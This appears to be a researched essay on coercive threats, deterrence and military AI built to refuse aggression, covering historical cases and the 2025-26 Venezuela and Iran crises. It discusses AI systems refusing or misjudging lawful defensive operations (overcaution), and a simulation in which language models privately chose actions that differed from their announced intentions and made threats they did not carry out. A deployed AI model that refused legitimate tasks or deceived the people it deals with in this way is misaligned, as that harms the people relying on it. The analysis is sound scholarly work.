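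Threats can fail in the model because the challenger, Varda, does not know whether Ostrel's government is tough, meaning that it would suffer relatively little from war, or weak. Varda can make a safe demand that either kind of government would accept, or a larger one that only a weak government would accept. The table applies Sechser's formulas to invented figures for Varda before and after rearmament.

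| | Before rearming | After rearming |
|---|---|---|
| Varda's chance of winning | 40% | 60% |
| Cost of war to Varda | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a tough Ostrel | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of war to a weak Ostrel | 20 | 30 |
| Safe demand | 50 | 75 |
| Risky demand | 60 | 90 |

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Ostrel is tough. Before rearming, Varda's expected gain is 48 from the risky demand and 50 from the safe one, so it makes the safe demand. After rearming, the expected gains are 78 and 75, so it makes the risky demand. Its success rate falls from 100 to 70 per cent, but its expected gain rises from 50 to 78.

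Ostrel also has to think about the next demand. If a weak Ostrel gives up 90, Varda learns that it is weak and can demand 90 again in the next dispute. If Ostrel refuses and fights, Varda takes it for a tough state and will ask for only 75 next time. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a second dispute of equal value. By giving way, Ostrel then loses an extra 7.5 on average, so it refuses anything above 82.5, although it would have accepted 90 if it were sure Varda would not come back. Before Varda rearmed, the same fear would have lowered Ostrel's limit by only 5. So a target can have more reason to resist a strong challenger than a weak one.

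*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses the term "reputation cost" for what a target loses by giving in. A challenger that understands this loss can make up for it by demanding less or offering something in return. According to *Goliath's Curse*, strong challengers often fail to do this, partly because their military strength contributes to their poor information about the target.

Sechser uses Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939 as an example. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border farther from Leningrad. At one point his negotiators kept pointing to islands on a map and asking whether Finland might give them up, to find out how much it would concede. Stalin passed up several chances to accept Finnish counter-offers because he did not believe Finland would dare to fight. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed, although Stalin gained more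 land than he had first demanded.

Other scholars also blame the size of the demands. Sechser's review of Chamberlain's book mentions Phil Haun, who found that the United States often demands a change of government or valuable home territory, and Allen and Fordham, who think that powerful states in general ask for too much. If they are right, the United States could succeed more often by demanding less, and its past record understates what its threats could achieve. The constraint would push Varda some way back towards the left-hand column of the table. Varda would demand less and might succeed more often.

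### Nuclear threats

A state whose AI refuses aggression might try to compel others with its nuclear weapons instead. Whether this would work is disputed.

In Sechser's dataset, nuclear states succeeded only six times against targets without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union succeeded against France over Suez in 1956 and against Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the Soviet threat of 1956 could plausibly have invoked nuclear weapons. He and Matthew Fuhrmann built on this in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), arguing that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence but poor for compellence. Nuclear weapons are little use for seizing a mine or a province, and using one over a limited demand would provoke such a backlash that the target has good reason to doubt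 the threat.

Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, found in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He reasoned that a government which would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had also found, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises. Sechser called their study sophisticated but could not explain why its results differed from his.

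The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal ask who won a crisis, and a state can win by keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a target obeyed a demand for change. They also measure nuclear advantage differently. Sechser's table records only whether one side had nuclear weapons and the other had none, so it counts the Cuban missile crisis as a threat made without a nuclear advantage. Kroenig compares the sizes of arsenals, and the American arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one in 1962. But nuclear superiority may not explain the outcome, because the United States also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba.

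If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear weapons would be a poor replacement for the conventional threats that the constraint removes. Kroenig's findings suggest that a large nuclear power would have a better chance of making up the loss, but mainly against other nuclear states.

### Bombing as coercion

Drones lower the cost of air strikes more than that of any other kind of force, so the value of the threats a constrained state would lose depends partly on how well bombing coerces. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives in, with denial, which destroys the military means by which the target hopes to win until it sees no point in holding out. He studied campaigns from the Second World War to the Gulf War of 1991 and concluded that denial sometimes works but punishment hardly ever does, because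 governments and their people will endure a great deal for aims they care about.

Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested this idea statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), using cases from 1917 to 1999. Targets whose armed forces were more vulnerable were more likely to give in, while the vulnerability of their civilians made no difference.

The American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972 shows how hard such cases are to judge. North Vietnam signed a peace agreement soon afterwards, so Chamberlain counted the campaign as a success. Sechser points out that Hanoi had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and that it broke the agreement two years later by conquering the South. Pape thought the bombing hardly changed the terms, and that it helped by weakening North Vietnam's conventional strategy rather than by making Hanoi fear more punishment. On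 that view, the bombing worked more like brute force than coercion.

If Pape is right, Varda would lose little when its drones refused to bomb a few depots as a warning. It would lose more when they refused a campaign large enough to break Ostrel's army, because bombing can sometimes coerce a government by making the threat of defeat believable. But Pape's evidence comes mostly from wars already under way, and Sechser's dataset excludes wartime threats. A government not yet at war may react differently to a threat to bomb it.

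### Threats that nobody needs to make

These counts leave out concessions made before any demand. If Ostrel fears that Varda will attack, it may lower the price of its copper before Varda asks. Historians will then find no threat, even though fear of attack caused the concession. Sechser's dataset misses fewer successes than the usual lists of crises because it includes targets that complied at once, but it still requires an explicit demand.

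Governments also choose when to threaten, which distorts the record further. Suppose Varda has 100 disputes with its neighbours over a generation. In 50, its strength is so obvious that the neighbour gives way without being asked. In another 30, the neighbour would so clearly refuse that Varda never raises the matter. Varda makes open threats in the other 20, where neither side is sure of the outcome, and 8 of them work. A historian who counted only open threats would report a success rate of 40 per cent, although Varda's ability to attack has decided 58 disputes in its favour. All 58 are at risk once its neighbours learn that its machines will refuse to attack.

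Fearon made a similar argument about deterrence. An alliance should make a promise of protection more believable, but among the crises that historians can study, alliances may be associated with failed deterrence. Potential attackers who took the alliance seriously never started a crisis, leaving only the most determined ones. Strong challengers may likewise make their open threats against stubborn neighbours, because the timid ones gave in long ago. If so, the low success rates of rich and nuclear-armed states do not mean that money and nuclear weapons reduce their leverage.

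This is a good reason not to treat 41.4 per cent as a measure of the value of compellence, but it does not provide a better figure. Nobody can count unspoken demands, so people who stress them can claim the loss is as large as they like. Lists of threats also leave out some of the damage that threats do. For example, a neighbour may buy missiles or join a hostile alliance because it expects a demand that never comes.

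### Language models in simulated crises

A simulation avoids part of this problem because it records every threat and every turn on which nobody made one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

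Threats usually failed. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and other signals. For the use of tactical nuclear weapons, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. De-escalation meant only that a model used less force than before, so few of these cases would meet Sechser's standard of full compliance.

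The rules of the game partly explain this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that backed down was likely to lose territory. A real government may give up an island to save its cities, but the scoring gave the models little reason to do so. Payne also based the two states loosely on the Cold War rivals and described their leaders as worried about credibility or prestige.

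The 285 threats also lack variety, since GPT-5.2 made 241 of them. It often failed to act on its threats, which taught its opponents to ignore its warnings. Many of the threats were deterrent, such as promises to retaliate for a nuclear launch. It is impossible to tell whether the threats helped at all without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

GPT-5.2's losses in games without a deadline are limited evidence about a state whose military AI refuses aggression. GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained in those games, and its rivals exploited this and beat it every time. But it held back even when it was losing territory, whereas a military AI that refuses only aggression would fight hard in defence. GPT-5.2 also dropped its restraint when the scenario set a deadline, escalating sharply and winning three-quarters of those games.

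States might not behave like any of these models. Payne suggests the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they have no cities or voters to lose. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may act differently. He recommends using such simulations to study strategy only after researchers have checked them against human behaviour. For now, the simulations are better evidence of how AI advisers might reason than of how often governments yield to threats.

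### What a success is worth

Even an accurate success rate would not settle how much a state loses when it gives up compellence. That depends on what it gains when a threat works and what it pays when one fails. If a success brings G and a failure costs L, a threat is worth making when its chance of success is above

L / (G + L).

Suppose Varda gains 100 from a successful threat. If it can drop a failed demand and lose only 20 through embarrassment, it needs to succeed only 17 per cent of the time, and even the low success rate of nuclear challengers in Sechser's table would be enough. If failure leads to a war in which it loses 90 and gains nothing, it needs to succeed more than 47 per cent of the time, and the average threat is not worth making.

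The American wars in Afghanistan, Iraq, Serbia and Libya all grew partly out of threats that failed. These wars make the average American threat look harmful, but one success like Cuba in 1962 could outweigh many failures. Sechser's dataset records the United States issuing compellent threats only 21 times in 84 years, about once every four years, so any judgement of their value will depend mostly on a few cases.

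A threat that succeeds for the challenger may still be disastrous for everyone else. Sechser's list includes Germany's 1938 demand that Austria give named individuals key cabinet posts, and Austria's compliance helped Hitler take over the country. Preventing successes like this is a benefit of making military AI refuse aggression, however that affects the challenger's leverage.

A constrained state could still impose sanctions, but these also have a poor record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott judged about a third of the cases they studied at least partly successful, and Pape argued that most of those successes were not real. Governments often turn to force because sanctions have already failed, and a threat with only a 40 per cent chance of success may then be their best remaining option.

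## Whether deterrence would weaken too

Compellence's poor record makes it easier to give up, but only if the state can still deter attacks on itself and its allies. Supporters of the constraint assume that it can, but critics have three reasons for doubt. Other governments may conclude that a state that won't coerce also won't fight. A rival may seize a piece of land, and the defender would then need compellence to get it back. And an AI that is cautious about starting wars may hold back in the middle of one.

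### Reputation for resolve

Schelling held that commitments are interdependent. He wrote that Washington in effect told Moscow that it had to react in one place because otherwise Moscow would not believe it would react in another. In his extreme example, if the United States let the Soviet Union have California, nobody could persuade Moscow that Oregon and Florida were different. Suppose Varda demands Kesh, Varda's AI refuses to support the attack, and the president drops the demand. By Schelling's reasoning, Ostrel and Tarn may both conclude that Varda would also give way if someone crossed the river.

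Press, in *What causes credibility?* (2001), looked for this kind of inference in American and British archives and did not find it. He studied how officials judged Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. Moscow repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, yet its credibility grew. Press concluded that leaders believe a threat when the other side has the power to carry it out and an important interest at stake. The same officials nevertheless worried constantly about their own reputation. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press reached a similar result for the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it shifted towards Germany.

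If Press is right, the constraint does little to weaken deterrence, because Varda cares as much about its own bank of the river as before and its machines will fight to defend it.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that critics such as Press looked for the effects of reputation too late in a dispute. During a crisis, officials talk about new information such as troop movements. They have no need to mention the other side's past conduct because it has already shaped their view of what that side cares about. The effect should appear earlier, when a government decides whether to start a dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 to examine which countries other states chose to challenge. In their main measure, a country earned a bad reputation by yielding in a dispute without using force, and a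 good one by using force and winning. Either reputation faded to nothing over ten years.

| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| A country that yielded last year, against one that had not yielded for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same comparison, leaving out challenges by the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| A country that yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
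| A country with no victory in ten years, against one that won last year | 50% higher |

A change of leader made no clear difference, so a bad reputation would probably outlast the government that earned it. But yielding on other issues had no statistically significant effect on challenges over territory, and Schelling's California argument depends on a stronger link than that.

These are correlations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military power, alliances, geography and the number of disputes a country gets into, but some weakness missing from their data might cause a country both to yield and to face another challenge. Part of the very large figure for territory may also come from the same dispute resuming. *The Credibility Myth Revisited* objects that the study doesn't measure reputation at all. In a reply on the website War on the Rocks, the same critic accepted that a state's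 record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

Even if reputation matters as much as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think, an AI's refusal is unusual evidence about the government that owns it. When a government backs down, observers infer that it cares little about the issue or finds war very costly. If they know its AI would have refused in any case, they have another explanation for why it backed down.

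Suppose Tarn thinks that Varda is equally likely to be resolute or timid. Without a constraint, a resolute Varda drops a demand that meets resistance 20 per cent of the time, and a timid one drops it 80 per cent of the time. If Varda gives up on Kesh, Tarn lowers its estimate of the chance that Varda is resolute from 50 to 20 per cent. With a binding constraint, even a resolute Varda has to drop the demand 90 per cent of the time, and a timid one 95 per cent. The same retreat then lowers Tarn's estimate only to 49 per cent.

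This protection works only if Tarn knows about the constraint and believes that the president cannot switch it off. Publicizing the constraint therefore weakens Varda's compellent threats but protects its deterrent ones. A government that stops making unlawful demands also has fewer occasions to back down in public.

Adopting the constraint might affect Varda's reputation too. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that leaders' choices at home can shape their reputation abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. A parliament that adopted the constraint while cutting the army would look timid, but it would be less likely to seem weak if it bought ammunition and air defences instead. No army has yet announced such a constraint, so how foreign officials would react is a guess.

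### When a rival has already taken the land

A fait accompli, such as Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, reverses the roles because the defender must then either persuade the intruder to leave or drive it out.

Such seizures are common. Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) describes a crisis as a game of finding ways to advance without attacking, whereas most theorists had seen it as a contest of threats. He later counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Over the same period, he found only 13 publicly declared threats that made another state cede territory. In his 2015 thesis, two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an unclear stretch of border.

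The count gives some support to the view that a constrained state loses little, since states that want land rarely get it by threatening. It also shows that a constrained state would have to deter land seizures. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's new book finds that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have persisted, and that attackers now more often take a little land first and then try to avoid a war.

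In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman warned that a state can credibly deter an outright attack and still fail to deter a fait accompli, and that declaring its policy clearly does not solve the problem. He often prefers tripwires, which are small forces placed in an intruder's path, such as the garrison in West Berlin. Schelling wrote that the garrison's 7,000 American troops could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. A tripwire is defensive, so the constraint would normally allow it. On disputed ground, however, sending one can be a provocation or even a fait accompli itself, and an AI might decline to help.

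### The Falklands in 1982

On 2 April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British colony it had long claimed. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the decision to invade as an example of reputation influencing a state's choices. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from the Suez crisis of 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain negotiated over its colonies rather than fighting for them. References to past cases like these disappeared once the crisis began, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would expect.

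Britain now had to compel a withdrawal. On 3 April, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 502 that Argentina remove its forces, but did not authorise the use of force. Britain claimed self-defence under Article 51 and sent a naval task force some 8,000 miles. The approaching ships served as a threat while American and then UN mediators looked for a settlement. On 17 May, Britain gave the UN Secretary-General its final terms and asked for an answer within two days. Argentina rejected this ultimatum, British troops landed on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. The war killed 649 Argentines, 255 British servicemen and three islanders.

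Britain tried to compel Argentina to leave the Falklands, failed, and then retook the islands by force. A well-built constraint would have permitted both the threats and the force, since both responded to an armed attack. But an AI could have mistaken Britain for the aggressor, because fighting on the islands had stopped within a day of Argentina's invasion, and seven weeks later Britain was sending an invasion fleet of its own. The distance explained the delay, and the occupation that the fleet was sent to end had continued throughout.

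An AI might also have hesitated because Argentina claimed the islands. An AI willing to fight only for land with an undisputed owner would have been useless in 1982 and would be useless in most of the places that states seize. A better test is who was peacefully governing the territory when the troops arrived. There is a precedent for this in international law. In 2005, a claims commission held that Eritrea had acted unlawfully when it sent troops into the town of Badme in 1998, because Ethiopia was then peacefully administering it. The commission held this even though a separate commission had already ruled that Badme belonged to Eritrea.

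### Seizures that are years old

Britain recovered the Falklands in ten weeks, but Azerbaijan waited 26 years to recover territory it had lost to Armenian forces. In a war that ended with a ceasefire in 1994, those forces won control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, and of seven surrounding districts. Other states still regarded all of this land as Azerbaijan's. In 1993, the Security Council had passed four resolutions demanding withdrawal from occupied districts, but it did not authorise force. Negotiations went on for a generation after the ceasefire.

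On 27 September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked, relying heavily on Turkish and Israeli drones. Its president, Ilham Aliyev, said the fighting would stop if Armenia set a timetable for withdrawal. After 44 days and more than 6,000 deaths, Azerbaijan had recaptured much of the land by force. Armenia handed over three more districts under a truce that Russia brokered, so the offensive succeeded as compellence.

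Lawyers disagree about whether the offensive was lawful. Dapo Akande and Antonios Tzanakopoulos argued in 2021 that an occupation is a continuing armed attack, so the victim keeps its right of self-defence however long the occupation lasts. Tom Ruys and Felipe Rodríguez Silvestre replied that once a ceasefire has held for years, the ban on settling territorial disputes by force also applies to the new situation. An AI built on the first view would have helped Azerbaijan attack, and one built on the second would have refused.

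A time limit on recovering lost land has drawbacks for deterrence, and so does having no limit. If Varda's AI refused to help recover land lost more than, say, five years earlier, Tarn would know exactly how long it had to hold a stolen valley. If the right to recover land never lapsed, governments could use their AI to reopen wars that had ended decades earlier. Retaking land can also displace the people living there. In September 2023, Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled.

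Designers could make a signed ceasefire the cut-off. A machine can check that fairly easily, and the rule would have covered the Falklands but excluded the 2020 offensive. It would also give the victim of a seizure a reason to refuse a ceasefire, since it would lose the help of its own AI by signing. A softer version would have the AI stop treating old seizures as clear cases and require approval from a second body, such as parliament, before it supported an attack. That is probably the best available answer, though an occupier could still have some hope that the second body would refuse.

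### Compellence within a defensive war

Suppose Ostrel's army crosses the river and digs in on Varda's bank. Varda would lose thousands of lives driving it out directly. Varda instead bombs railway bridges and fuel depots deep inside Ostrel, and announces that the bombing will end when the troops go home.

This is compellence, but it is also self-defence if the strikes are necessary and proportionate to the aim of ending the attack. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian oil refineries similarly serve both purposes, because they reduce the fuel available to an invading army and put pressure on Moscow to stop. There is no reason for a constraint on starting wars to forbid such strikes, although the AI would still have to check that each target was lawful.

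A cautious system might refuse anyway. An AI choosing targets would see a depot 300 miles inside another country, perhaps months after the last border crossing. If its designers had taught it that armed reprisals are unlawful, an announcement that the bombing will continue until Ostrel obeys could make the bombing look like a reprisal. The AI might also mistake a lull for the end of the war, or misread proportionality as allowing Varda to do only as much damage as it has suffered.

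The Falklands War provides a test case. On 2 May 1982, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. The ship was outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands and was sailing away from the British fleet. An AI system that took the zone as the limit of the war would have refused to attack. But Britain had warned in April that it would treat threatening ships as hostile wherever they were, and the cruiser could have turned round. Argentina's major warships stayed near their coast for the rest of the war.

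One remedy is to settle the legal question once, at the start of the war. A human authority would certify that an armed attack was under way, and each system would then assess only whether a given strike served to end it. A drone would not have to reconsider the legal question for every target. But a government that controlled the certificate could falsely certify self-defence and use the systems for aggression. Russia claimed self-defence on the day it invaded Ukraine. The certificate would therefore need some outside check, such as a vote in parliament, that was fast enough for a real invasion.

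Machines that share one model also fail together. If each of 1,000 pilots independently refused one order in 20, about 950 would still fly. If 1,000 drones shared a model that misjudged one crisis in 20, all of them would stay on the ground in that crisis.

Still, deterrence can survive some risk of this. Suppose Ostrel would gain 100 from an invasion if Varda's machines failed to fight, and lose 40 if they did fight. Ostrel gains on average only if the chance of failure is above 40/140, or 29 per cent. An error in one crisis out of 20 is only 5 per cent. The danger is an attacker who can raise the chance of failure by choosing how to attack.

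### Staying below the AI's threshold

The obvious way to raise it is to attack in small steps. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name of this method to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who boasted of cutting off his rivals like slices of salami. The paper quotes Schelling on beginning an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and increasing it by imperceptible degrees. *Credible Commitments* gives a hypothetical example from Cold War Berlin. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union sends a division to keep things calm. Then it closes the corridor to West Berlin as an exercise of sovereignty, and the East Germans offer to supply the city. The Soviet Union ends up in control of Berlin, though no single step is plainly an invasion.

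Ostrel might begin against a constrained Varda by sending surveyors to an uninhabited island in the river. It might then send police to protect them, put up a fence, and replace the police with soldiers. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from less grave uses of force such as a "mere frontier incident". An AI that applied this distinction literally might find no armed attack at any stage. The United States rejects the distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

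Human governments already face this difficulty. Schelling noted that when the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers were able to interpret their obligations as not requiring force, and did so. But an opponent can never be sure how a president will respond to repeated provocations. Software may respond the same way to the same facts every time, so Ostrel could use small incursions to find the point at which the software would use force, and then stay just short of it.

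Part of this weakness comes from applying the constraint too widely. Removing surveyors and police from one's own island is not aggression, and neither is shooting down an intruding drone, so the AI should help with both without waiting for an armed attack. The threshold then matters only when Varda wants to strike across the border. For those cases, designers could have the system add up Ostrel's moves over several months and keep some of the criteria secret. But the neighbours whom the constraint is meant to reassure would then know less about it.

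Varda could also commit in advance to fighting back. Schelling describes a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order. They were to assume that any order to stop was false, and to go on resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of 1940 was similar. Military AI with standing instructions of this kind would refuse to start a war and be very hard to talk out of defending against one. Lonergan thinks autonomy may make threats more credible if a state can signal it to the adversary, which the opacity of AI makes difficult. She also warns that decisions a government cannot easily reverse make it harder to reassure anyone. Such instructions would make a false alarm especially dangerous, so they suit unmistakable attacks, such as armoured columns crossing a bridge, much better than ambiguous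 ones.

### Korea and the case for dropping compellence

*Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (Pauly, 2025) argues that giving up compellence would strengthen deterrence, though it is about the American and South Korean alliance and doesn't discuss AI. Deterring North Korea implies the promise "we won't hurt you unless you hurt us first." The alliance also wants the North to disarm, and threats to compel disarmament contradict that promise. If Pyongyang expects punishment however it behaves, it has less reason to hold back.

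Military preparations add to the problem. Washington can strike deep inside North Korea, and Seoul is building its own means of striking first with conventional weapons. Pauly warns officials in both capitals not to assume Pyongyang believes that they plan no such attack, even if that seems obvious to them. A leader who fears a sudden strike on himself has reasons to fire early, or to let subordinates launch if he dies. A 2022 North Korean law mentions "automatic" procedures for using nuclear weapons, which may mean that subordinates would launch after his death. Pauly therefore recommends setting aside talk of denuclearisation for now, seeking a freeze, and reviving measures from a 2018 agreement such as no-fly zones and the removal of guard posts.

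An anti-aggression constraint would fit this advice, because it draws the same distinction as the deterrent promise. If Pyongyang believed in the constraint, it would have less reason to fire early in a crisis, and this benefit would be largest where a war would be worst.

North Korea might well not believe that the constraint would prevent an attack, since it cannot inspect the software and the alliance has plenty of aircraft and missiles that need no AI. The constraint would also complicate South Korea's plans to destroy missiles that are about to launch, because lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first. An AI that waited for the first missile to land would reassure the North but leave Seoul less safe.

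North Korea has also used limited force when nobody was threatening to attack it. In 2010, an international investigation blamed it for sinking the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, which killed 46 sailors, and later that year its artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing four people. South Korea promised to answer such attacks more harshly. A constrained AI could help South Korea return fire during a shelling, but not retaliate a week later. Pauly's argument is therefore most convincing about the danger of a large war that begins in fear. More reassurance may do nothing to prevent small attacks by a government that already feels safe behind its nuclear weapons, and the alliance would need quick local defences to replace the reprisals it had given up.

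## What refusal would have changed in the Venezuela and Iran crises

In the Venezuela and Iran crises of 2025 and 2026, the United States made demands of a weaker country, set deadlines, used limited force and then attacked. American forces were using language models at the time, so the two crises give some idea of how much such threats depend on AI that agrees to help.

### Venezuela

In August 2025, the United States doubled its reward for the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to $50 million and sent warships to the southern Caribbean. From 2 September, American forces attacked boats they said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. Officials at first spoke mainly of stopping the drug trade. In November, President Trump called Maduro, and people who knew about the call told reporters that Trump had given him about a week to leave the country.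 Maduro stayed. Trump declared Venezuela's airspace closed, and in December he announced a blockade of oil tankers under American sanctions, to last until Venezuela returned oil, land and other assets he said it had stolen.

Maduro called up his militia and offered to talk about drugs and oil, but would not give up power. Before dawn on 3 January 2026, American troops seized him and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. According to Martínez Sánchez in *Las condiciones en la próxima audiencia de Maduro*, the operation was called Absolute Resolve and ended with both of them in a Brooklyn jail.

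After its threat failed, Washington used brute force to get what Maduro would not give, then went back to coercion. NTV's *ABD alıkoymuştu. Maduro ve eşinin dokunulmazlık talebi reddedildi* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a possible second wave of attacks and said American oil companies would go into Venezuela. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and opened the oil industry to them. Washington has recognised her as head of state since March, according to Perfil's *El gobierno de Trump pidió que la Justicia de EE.UU. otorgue inmunidad* (2026). She had just seen what happened to a president who defied Trump's threat, which may be why the second threat worked better than the first.

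Trump justified the raid as a response to an attack on American sovereignty. His ambassador told the UN Security Council that it was a law-enforcement operation against a man under indictment. Critics answered that drug trafficking is a crime rather than an armed attack, that the Council had not authorised the raid, and that an arrest warrant does not give a state the right to send troops into another country. The court hearing the criminal case may never rule on whether the raid was legal. Maduro claims immunity as a head of state, and the court had not ruled on this by 1 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity* (2026).

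### Iran

In March 2025, Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks on the country's nuclear programme and allowing about two months for a deal. The talks began in April. The United States later demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and Iran refused. On 13 June, two days before another round of talks was due, Israel attacked Iran. Trump called for Iran's unconditional surrender, then said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. Three days later, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

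The American government told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The main objection is that Israel attacked first, without evidence that Iran was about to attack it, and a state that helps an aggressor cannot claim collective self-defence.

The threats resumed in January 2026, when Trump warned Iran against killing protesters. By February, his government also wanted limits on Iran's missiles and on its support for armed groups abroad. On 19 February, he gave Iran a deadline of 10 to 15 days. The two sides met in Geneva a week later, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked, killing Khamenei in the opening strikes. The US government again claimed to be defending the country and its allies, while critics again replied that no Iranian attack was imminent and added that negotiations were still going on.

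Iran responded by attacking its Gulf neighbours and closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, according to Naharnet's *Clock is ticking for Iran and US* (2026). Washington now needed Iran to let ships through. Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power stations unless it reopened the strait, but postponed the deadline several times. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, shortly before the last deadline expired. When traffic did not recover, Trump blockaded Iran's ports. Báo Mới's *Tổng thống Mỹ tuyên bố không còn tìm kiếm thỏa thuận* reports that the United States lifted the blockade after a preliminary deal in June and reimposed it on 14 July, when the deal broke down. The deal had allowed 60 days to reach a final settlement. On the last of those days, the two sides were further apart than when Trump signed the deal, according to ABC7 Los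 Angeles' *60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026).

By December, each side was trying to outlast the other. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*, Iran's consumer prices had risen 88.7 per cent in a year, while Gulf producers were exporting about 80 per cent as much oil as before the war, much of it in convoys under American protection. Iran offered to reopen the strait within two days if Washington met seven conditions, including lifting the blockade and sanctions. It also threatened to stop everyone else's oil exports if it could not export its own. The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026) reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that the blockade would not make Iran give in as long as Iran could keep oil prices high.

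The American demand had meanwhile become unclear. STL.News' *Trump Iran Ultimatum, Nov. 23* (2026) reports that Trump warned he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year unless Iran accepted an agreement that kept it from getting a nuclear weapon. On 1 December, he said he was not looking for any agreement. He still planned to decide in January what to do, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*. A government that hears both statements can't tell what it would have to do to avoid the strikes.

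### What the AI reportedly did

Official sources confirm little beyond the military's use of AI. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to an order by the federal appeals court in Washington quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The order does not name the operations. The military has also confirmed using advanced AI tools against Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

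The more specific claims come from news reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera for the claim that the military used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro, but doesn't explain what the model did. Claude may have helped choose a route into Caracas, or it may only have summarised documents.

Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that officers consulted Claude about targeting during the war with Iran. He also cites a Washington Post report that Claude, combined with Palantir's Maven system, had turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". If that is accurate, AI played a much larger role in Iran than it is known to have played in Venezuela. Neither report describes a model objecting that the war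 was unlawful.

### Analysis: what a constrained AI would have refused

Nobody can know how an AI with an anti-aggression constraint would have acted in these crises. The table gives judgements based on the public facts, for a broad constraint covering all unlawful force and a narrow one covering only manifest aggression.

| Operation | Broad constraint | Narrow constraint | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
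| Strikes on alleged drug boats | Refuse | Probably help | Crews could do it |
| Raid to seize Maduro | Refuse | Probably refuse | Crews could do it, perhaps at more risk |
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Probably refuse | Might help | Crews could do it |
| Attack on Iran, February 2026 | Refuse | Refuse | Crews could do it, but more slowly |
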